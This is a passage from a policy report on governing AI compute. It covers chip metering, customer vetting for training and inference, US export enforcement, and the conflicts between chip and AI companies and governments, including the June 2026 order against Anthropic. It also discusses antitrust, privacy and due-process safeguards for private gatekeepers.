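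Companies that train on their own chips have no rental bills to check, but the chips record some evidence of their use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, which engineers could adapt to report how much computation a chip had done. Ansari considers this the cheapest form of metering and also the weakest, because the counters were designed for finding faults and the chip's owner can access them through software. They would suit an auditor who broadly trusted the company, but one who suspected Google of hiding a training run would need a more secure meter.

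Governments have not solved this problem either. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it relies on figures the developers report themselves, as Biden's order did. Ansari found no independent technical way to check such figures in the American, European or British systems.

### Why running models is harder to vet than training them

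Training a frontier model involves a large, identifiable customer and a long computation, while running one can involve millions of short requests, many of them from other software. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that this makes know-your-customer (KYC) duties much harder to apply to running models than to training them, even though the same compute providers host both.

A compute provider that rents 1,000 chips to a software company may know that the chips are running a finished model. The company's users might be asking that model to answer customer complaints or to find security flaws, and both tasks use the chips in much the same way and could produce identical bills. The software company can see the requests unless it has passed the service on to another business. The compute provider usually cannot see them, and Nvidia certainly cannot. Reading individual requests would intrude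 on users' privacy far more than counting the chips in a training run.

The amount of computing used is a poor guide to danger. A bank may use thousands of chips for routine paperwork, while a harmful request may need only a fraction of one chip for an hour. A model can also become more capable after training if its operator gives it more time to reason or has it try a problem repeatedly. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does much more work on each answer. A ceiling on training operations would not count that extra work.

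Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. For fifteen of them, some commercial technology already exists, such as the systems companies use to watch for abuse. But these fifteen are ready only when a cooperative company hosts the model and its users have limited or moderate skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

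Suppliers can still control how much compute a customer has for running models by limiting how many chips it buys or rents. This would restrict how many copies a developer could run at once. The limit would be crude, because useful and harmful work would compete for the same chips. For more selective limits, the gatekeeper has to be the company that hosts the model.

### What the government can see for itself

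BIS can draw on information that no supplier has. Tavenner reports that it finds suspected diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' admissions and visits to foreign sites. Prosecutions and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Feldgoise does not think enforcement could stop smuggling completely, and describes the aim as finding and breaking up the large networks.

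BIS staff are thinly spread. Congress gave the agency about $191 million for 2024 and raised this to about $235 million for 2026. Nvidia took in more than that in five hours during the quarter to October 2026. In 2023 BIS carried out about 1,500 foreign site visits, a record at the time, covering every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools. It had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, with help from visiting agents and embassy staff. In 2025 CNAS counted one such officer for all of South-east Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected chip diversion takes place. CSIS recommends hiring more investigators, posting more of them abroad and giving BIS better tools for analysing supply chains.

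Nvidia has more frequent contact with data centres than BIS does. Its engineers install and repair equipment, and its Fleet Intelligence software can report from the machines every day. BIS cannot inspect every customer that often, so it could use the software's data to choose which few to visit. But it would then depend on records that Nvidia's customers supply and Nvidia manages. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether officials will see the data outside audits.

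The government's advantage is that it can demand answers. BIS can subpoena documents and testimony in the United States, and its agents can search with a warrant and make arrests. BIS can compare a supplier's account with the records of a server maker, a shipping company and a bank, none of which has to show Nvidia anything. Investigators can also watch a shipment without warning the seller. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips they thought were at high risk of reaching China.

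These powers are weaker abroad, where BIS needs the host government's consent to visit a data centre, and that government may delay or refuse. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a visit for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

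## Whether firms can act apart from their governments

A company's commitment is an alternative to state policy only if the company can keep it when its government wants something else. Most of Nvidia's restrictions followed American pressure, so they are poor evidence of whether companies can do this. Disagreements between companies and governments are better evidence, and there have been several since January 2025.

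### Changing American rules

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration agreed to let H20 sales resume |
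| December 2025 | President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | BIS began to consider H200 applications one by one |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted remote access and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the H20 halt lasted three months. A chip takes longer than that to get from fabrication to shipment.

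The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. The November withdrawal removed the rule's controls on trained models but kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. A later administration could use that reach to restore worldwide licensing.

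In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman expect the United States to keep favouring export controls led by the executive branch over large-scale industrial policy. These controls have changed often, partly because presidents can tighten or relax them without a vote in Congress.

Officials also disagree among themselves. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If these accounts are right, a company that dislikes a policy may only need to find one senior official who shares its view.

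The government also had a financial interest in the H200 sales. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and were subject to a 25% tariff there. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. A 25% tariff on that amount would be about $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget.

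### What Beijing allowed in

Few H200s reached China even after the United States permitted their sale. In February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler still described exports as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

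By then the main obstacle was China's own government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese officials admitting the chips in small numbers. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. The Standard reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, but that it allowed companies to use those chips in Hong Kong.

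In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so legally these chips were already there. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile's computing power is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025. However, the reported number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even if the entire $2.4 billion in sales were for these chips, the price would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

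Beijing had acted against Nvidia's products before. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Such guidance weakens any limit imposed through Nvidia's sales terms, because a company that buys from Huawei instead doesn't have to accept those terms.

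### Chinese penalties for obeying foreign rules

China can also punish companies for applying other countries' restrictions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies and individuals from carrying out foreign states' "discriminatory" measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets victims sue for damages in Chinese courts. The Commerce Ministry keeps an Unreliable Entity List of foreign companies that it accuses of cutting off or discriminating against Chinese ones, and can bar them from trading with or investing in China. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, the research firm that had found TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei processor.

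When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020, Chinese competition regulators approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying China on fair terms. In September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. They did not explain how, but Nvidia could not have supplied its best chips without breaking American law.

A ceiling that applied to customers of every nationality would be easier to defend in China than Nvidia's 51% condition, which singles out Chinese companies. But a Chinese court might treat the ceiling as a foreign restriction if American officials had encouraged it. This threat is more serious for ASML, which still depends on Chinese sales, than for Nvidia.

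### The order to Anthropic

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could overrule a company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American export law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

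The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but considered the example it had seen minor. It obeyed, but argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from being released, and that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in law.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. His resistance did not matter once the request became an order. The government later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June it told Anthropic that neither model still needed an export licence, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable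 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic promised to let officials test future models before release.

The episode also affected OpenAI, which had received no order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of the administration, calls this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. An executive order issued on 2 June had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block such a system if it had no basis in statute. Anthropic needed its models back within weeks, so that legal weakness was little help to the company.

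Chip suppliers probably have even less room to resist their governments. Lawyers can dispute how far export law covers access to a model, but BIS has controlled sales of advanced chips since 2022. A compute provider with good customer records could at least obey a narrow order without disconnecting all its customers, but those records would also make narrow orders easier for the government to issue.

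### What ASML's monopoly was worth

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so if any company could give its home country influence over such rules, it should be ASML. Bradford and colleagues write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage". The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that the United States could not simply impose its export controls because "the Americans need us too."

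In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether a chokepoint gives its owner leverage. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted ASML to stop selling China its immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines but can still make 7-nanometre chips. Dylan chose ASML because it was the case most likely to show leverage. If ASML gave the Netherlands little, a weaker chokepoint would probably give its owner less.

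Some of the history does look like leverage. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, in October 2022. The head of BIS called this a "down payment" that showed allies the United States was bearing some of the cost itself. The Dutch agreed to a deal in January 2023, but ASML was still shipping the machines to China a year later. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

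The former officials mostly gave other explanations for these events. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences in January 2024 after American complaints. The United States could have applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and the Biden administration did not use it earlier mainly because it valued its alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

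Dylan concludes that ASML by itself gave the Netherlands little leverage. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from San Diego. The Dutch government could have hurt the United States by withholding the machines, but doing so would have ruined its own most important company. Dylan argues that to have real leverage, a country must control something the stronger power cannot easily replace, lose less than that power if supplies stop, and be able to withstand its retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

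The study covers one negotiation, as the participants remembered it, and former American officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. The Biden administration also showed restraint, so an ally might expect less from a president who cares less about alliances. The Dutch were resisting an American restriction, and nobody tested whether they could use EUV machines to make the United States accept a limit on its own AI developers, although Dylan's reasoning suggests they could not.

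Still, the delay had lasting effects. ASML reportedly shipped 37 immersion machines to China in October and November 2023 alone, and those machines can make chips for many years. A company that cannot stop a restriction may still sell a great deal before it takes effect.

The results suggest that suppliers will struggle to act independently of governments. ASML had to deal with both the Dutch and American governments, and the Dutch prime minister reportedly reprimanded its chief executive over sales to China. Moving to another country would not free such a company from American law, which applies to products that contain American parts or software.

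### If companies want a limit and their government does not

Suppose Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon agreed to enforce Aguirre's ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> operations while the US government opposed it. The present situation is close to this, since Trump rejected the industry's proposed slowdown in September.

American companies are usually free to turn down a sale that the government merely allows. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, although the US still permitted the sales. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice but notes that China was already refusing most of the chips. New American restrictions had appeared the day before the announcement, and Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said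 that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia may well have acted independently, but it gave up only about 2% of its quarterly revenue, and no official seems to have objected.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test because the company refused a government demand. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which led to a court fight. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which signed its own contract to provide AI for classified work.

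A joint ceiling set by the main chip designers would leave the government with fewer alternatives than Anthropic's refusal did, so it would be more effective and officials would have more reason to break it. They could challenge it under competition law as an agreement between rivals, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. An administration that sees AI as a race with China could argue that a frontier developer's chip order counts as one.

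Some parts of the commitment would probably survive, such as recording where chips go, checking who owns customers and refusing suspicious foreign buyers. The government has little reason to stop suppliers from doing these things, and BIS already wants them to do most of them. A refusal to supply the Pentagon, or a leading American developer with the president's support, probably would not last long.

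### If the government wants a limit and companies do not

The law would bind firms here, at least formally. Anthropic complied within hours, and Nvidia stopped selling the H20 when it had to. Neither could have moved its business out of the government's reach in time.

The companies would then try to change the rule or profit before it took effect. Trump allowed the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed made most of its purchases just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November restrictions to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress expects demand from other customers to make up the difference. That demand might not be enough under a universal ceiling, so Nvidia would have more reason to oppose one.

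A limit of this kind could therefore start quickly but not last. Chatham House likewise argues that controls in general work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. It advises other countries to spread their digital infrastructure among several partners.

In both cases the government has more power than the company. It can stop a company quickly, while a company can only delay, lobby or go to court. Company commitments are an alternative to state agreements mainly on matters where the government has no strong view, and it has a strong view about a ceiling on the leading American developers.

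### Whether governments would follow

Supporters of company commitments can reply that companies don't need to defy a government if they can act before it settles on a policy. Officials who have to write rules in a hurry may adopt what the industry already does. Bove reports that after Anthropic's models returned, the company proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic hoped these would become the basis of rules for the whole industry, and even the start of a template for international coordination.

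There is some evidence that a company's practices can shape what its government expects of other firms. Before the June order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected users and only later released Fable, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The government followed the same pattern when it let selected companies use Mythos again, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was similar. Within a few months, officials expected OpenAI to follow Anthropic's cautious approach to releasing a model.

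But the officials also took over the decision about when a wider release could follow. The administration has not published the framework it now uses, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers. The government adopted a practice that gave it more control and did not stop American companies from building more powerful models, whereas a ceiling would stop them.

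Companies would also have to keep their promises until a government was ready to follow. Gene-synthesis companies kept theirs for 15 years, but they gave up little by doing so. Anthropic kept its pledge to pause for less than three years.

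## Risks of private gatekeepers and proposed safeguards

A gatekeeper that keeps its promises and catches violators can still do harm. It can use what it learns about competitors, turn away customers who have done nothing wrong, or refuse someone because an official quietly asked it to.

### Vetting one's competitors

A compute provider that vets frontier developers learns about their plans. Suppose a developer asks Google, which trains competing models, for 100,000 chips for four months from March. Google then knows roughly how large the developer's next model will be and that it probably won't be ready before July. A provider can learn this much from any large order, but a vetting scheme would also make the developer explain what the computation is for.

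Nvidia has reportedly begun to collect similar information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. The lists could help Nvidia spot front companies. They would also show it which AI developers are growing fastest, which is useful to Nvidia because it invests in AI developers.

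A provider could use its position to delay a rival, for instance by demanding more documents just before a training run, or to enforce rules less strictly for a partner. Heim and colleagues focus on the second risk, warning that when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, both gain from misreporting how much compute the developer has used.

Nobody has shown that a cloud company has abused customer checks in either way, but online retail offers a precedent. In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using confidential data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business. Amazon disputed the accusation, but in 2022 it promised not to use such data.

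Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for compute providers, with rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Alternatively, an independent body could vet the customer instead of the cloud provider, and tell the provider only how many chip-hours it may sell. This would not help with Google's own training runs, and Heim and colleagues think a regulator may have to inspect the company directly for those.

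### When a joint refusal breaks the law

American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. Competitors who agree on whom to supply take a legal risk, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output. They can treat a joint refusal to sell either way. Automatic condemnation is more likely if the group has market power or controls something that others need to compete, and both are true of the leading chip suppliers.

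Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copies of their work. The guild had its own inspectors and tribunals, and the Court objected that it was acting as "an extra-governmental agency". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a later case in which engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. Under the rule of reason, courts consider effects on competition, so a chip supplier could not count on a judge to treat a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit.

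Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four ways in which AI developers might pause their work. The comparison carries over fairly well to suppliers that refuse to sell:

| Arrangement | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Nvidia refuses customers who exceed a ceiling | Low, though a dominant company has less freedom than others |
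| Competitors sign a contract | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon agree to refuse the same customers | High |
| Companies share an auditor | Each supplier separately agrees to stop sales when the same auditor reports a violation | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| The law requires it | A statute orders suppliers to refuse | None |

A promise by each chip designer to enforce the ceiling for as long as the others do looks very much like an agreement to limit output. A developer the group had refused could sue for three times its losses.

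Informal government approval would help only a little. A company can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a plan, but Felstead notes that official guidance does not stop private lawsuits and that a new administration may enforce the law differently. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

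Congress could protect more kinds of cooperation between companies. A 1993 law already guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners supply. Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption for companies that share information about dangerous models. That exemption might protect a shared register of large customers, but probably not a joint decision to refuse a customer.

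The president may not need a new law, because the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. An administration could also use the Act to break a ceiling. Before the government sponsors an agreement, the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. To use it for AI, the government would have to regard unrestricted AI as a threat to national defence, and its permission would not bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia.

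### Refusing whole groups of customers

Banks have shown how customer checks can lead to wholesale refusals. A bank earns little from a small money-transfer company, a thorough check is expensive, and a mistake can bring a very large fine, so it is cheaper to close the account and those of similar companies. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would drop them, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of money-transfer companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. These were mostly legitimate businesses, and they lost their accounts under a system that intercepts very little criminal money.

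Chip sellers reacted to the remote-access rule of November 2026 in much the same way. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter and published its report a week after the rule took effect. A summary of The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes cloud vendors as blocking all rentals to Chinese companies, a broader claim than CNBC's. The sellers' condition applies to new chips, and it is unclear how many neoclouds have ended existing rentals.

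Even so, the sellers demanded much more than the law requires. The rule applies only above a threshold, and companies above it can apply for licences. A Chinese start-up renting eight H100s uses about 1% of that threshold. Under Nvidia's own 51% condition, a neocloud could have sold almost half its services to such customers.

The sellers' caution makes commercial sense. At the late November price, eight B300s rent for about $41,000 a month, so spending $5,000 to investigate the customer's owners would take 12% of the first month's bill. Small customers can also together exceed the threshold, which gives sellers some reason to worry about them too. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, so the refusals may be losing sellers money. But chips are still scarce enough for sellers to expect other buyers.

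American officials who want to keep computing power from China may welcome this excessive caution. Under a universal ceiling, it would serve no purpose, because customers below the ceiling would be doing nothing wrong. The customers most at risk would probably be young companies, universities and foreign firms whose owners are hard to trace.

Asking suppliers to be reasonable is unlikely to be enough. Regulators told banks to judge each customer individually, yet in 2023 the US Treasury found that profitability was the main reason banks dropped whole groups. The European Union went further and gave legal residents a right to a basic bank account. A compute law could forbid suppliers from refusing customers on security grounds below a set number of chip-hours. It could also shield suppliers from punishment if they made the required checks and a customer deceived them. Without that protection,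 suppliers will probably refuse more customers as their legal risk grows. The Korea Daily reports that Nvidia has warned of significant legal risks for itself, its customers and its distributors if the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act.

### What providers would have to know

The harm to privacy depends mostly on how many people a scheme covers. The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, including someone renting a small server for a website. According to Heim and colleagues, a committee of industry executives advising the president had criticised the idea as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a technology think tank's view that customer checks by cloud companies are incompatible with other rules,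 such as privacy law.

Privacy campaigners worry about who else could demand the records. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Both rulings came from cases brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, and a duty to report European customers to the American government would invite another. Heim and colleagues add that American authorities used foreign-intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. AI developers also worry that close inspection of their work could reveal the model itself or how they trained it.

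Several designs would collect less:

- Providers could check only customers who approach the ceiling, as Egan and Heim propose.
- They could keep most records to themselves and report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.
- They could report to the government of the customer's own country, if it were an ally with similar rules.
- With "confidential computing", the chip's hardware could vouch for a fact about the job, such as its size, without showing the provider any code or data.

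Goemans and colleagues describe another design for services that run finished models. Software would scan a targeted group of users and keep logs only when it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The researchers doubt whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would have to do some of this monitoring.

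A high compute threshold would make it easier to collect less customer data. Heim and colleagues estimate that if the threshold were just above the size of today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to split its training among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers are large enough to handle a share of that training, so regulators could watch for such splitting without records on ordinary customers. The draft treaty's much lower threshold would bring back most of the privacy problems.

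### Refused without a reason

If a supplier refuses a developer, the developer may never find out why. In the United States, the constitutional right to a fair hearing applies to governments, not companies. Nvidia let the Asian buyers it dropped reapply, but it judged the applications itself. While chips are scarce, a supplier can say it has none left, and the customer cannot tell whether that is true.

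Some customers can go to court. Dahabshiil persuaded the High Court in London to make Barclays keep its account open until trial by arguing that the bank had abused a dominant position, and the two later settled. Few start-ups could afford such a case, and a developer that loses its compute for six months may go out of business before the court rules.

A cheaper remedy, based on American lending law, could be to require chip and cloud companies to give reasons when they turn customers away. A bank that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant within 30 days and either give its specific reasons or explain how to get them. But giving reasons can also warn a smuggler that a company is suspicious. American banks, for example, may not tell a customer that they have reported the customer's activity as suspicious.

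Airlines faced a similar conflict over the US government's no-fly list, because they had to turn passengers away without being able to explain why. In 2014 a federal court found the government's appeals process unconstitutional. The government then began telling Americans on the list that they were on it and, where it could, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeal panel for compute could similarly review all the evidence and give the customer a summary. The customer could keep a modest amount of compute until the panel ruled, ideally within a few weeks. Heim and colleagues recommend an appeal process but do not design one.

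A government-run process would not automatically be fairer. A company on the Entity List can ask a committee of officials to remove it, but American export law exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review.

### Pressure without an order

Governments can also use gatekeepers to get results they could not easily obtain openly. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Within about ten days, Amazon had removed WikiLeaks from its servers, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered any of this, and the United States had not charged WikiLeaks with a crime.

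Senator Joe Lieberman's staff asked Amazon about WikiLeaks the day before Amazon stopped hosting it, but Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the cause and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. PayPal justified its own cutoff by citing a State Department letter to WikiLeaks that described the group's possession of the cables as an ongoing violation of the law. In January 2011 the Treasury said it did not have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, but the payment companies kept their blockade in place. WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue. Its payment partner won a case against Visa's Icelandic agent in Iceland's Supreme Court in April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began.

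In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. The case concerned a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. A few weeks later the Court dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure had caused the decisions they challenged. A developer that suspected that an official had phoned Nvidia would have the same difficulty. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was much harsher than a phone call, but it was in writing, so Anthropic could disclose it publicly and dispute it.

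Suppliers could promise to act only on written government requests and to publish how many they receive, as many technology companies already do for requests for user data. A law could also require officials to record any requests they make to suppliers. The law would matter more, because a supplier that depends on the government for export licences may not want to complain publicly.

### Building around the gatekeeper

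A country that fears a gatekeeper will refuse it service has a reason to find another supplier, and this can reduce a regime's coverage even if the gatekeeper never refuses. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. A few months later, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

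Chips are much harder to replace than office software. Heim and colleagues list India, Japan and the United Kingdom among countries exploring their own compute capacity, and the European Union plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Most of these data centres will probably use American-designed chips. Dylan writes that such countries would depend less on others for AI but more on others for hardware and maintenance. The big cloud companies could no longer cut them off, but Nvidia could still refuse to supply chips. Weymouth likewise thinks even powerful states will need partners, because no country has all the compute, talent, energy and capital required.

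The greater danger to coverage is that countries replace the chips as well. Some of the former American officials Dylan interviewed had worried that heavy use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule would lead allies to "design out" American parts. China is already developing its own supply, and Huawei makes about 3% of new AI compute. Recent growth suggests that designers will add about 83 million H100e in 2027. If the share from uncommitted designers rose to 10%, nearly 6 million more H100e would fall outside the regime, enough for about 180 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at once. Memory shortages make that rise very unlikely by 2027, but the same shift a few years later would leave even more compute uncovered.

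One possible safeguard comes from nuclear diplomacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, so that a country that follows the rules can still get fuel if its suppliers cut it off for political reasons. This gives countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. A stockpile of AI chips would soon be out of date, so the equivalent would be a guaranteed place in the queue for new ones. Nvidia could offer this by contract, but the buyer would still have to trust the US government to let Nvidia deliver.

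### Which safeguards need a state

Companies could start on all five of the main safeguards without waiting for a law, but each has a part that they cannot supply.

| Safeguard | What companies can do | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Publish their thresholds and grounds for refusal | Stop officials from adding secret conditions |
| Independent audit | Hire an auditor and publish its findings | Oversee auditors and force unwilling companies to open their records |
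| Appeal | Agree to accept a panel's decisions | Bind suppliers that did not agree, and review secret government evidence |
| Separation of vetting from sales | Use a separate team or an outside body | Punish misuse of customers' information |
| Expiry dates | End each refusal after a set time unless a review renews it | Put time limits on government orders and antitrust permission |

Published criteria are the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and the most overdue, since Nvidia has published neither its 51% condition nor its demand for customer lists. Without them, an appeal would mean little because the panel would have nothing to judge the refusal against. Clear criteria do make it easier to stay just inside the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Suppliers could reduce this problem by publishing what they forbid but keeping their detection methods secret.

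Audits are less reliable when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A voluntary scheme could pay its auditors from a common fund, which would help, but it could not force a company that had left to give auditors access to its records.

Expiry dates work well for individual refusals and for antitrust permission. Agreements under the Defense Production Act, for example, last five years unless the government renews them. An expiry date on the ceiling would be risky, because developers could stockpile chips and wait for the ceiling to expire.

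The state is least dependable as a safeguard against a company's refusal to serve a customer when the state itself wants that refusal. A court can protect customers from their own government, but a Malaysian start-up that lost its chips because the US government informally asked the supplier to cut it off would have little chance in an American court. It would probably need the Malaysian government to take up its case.
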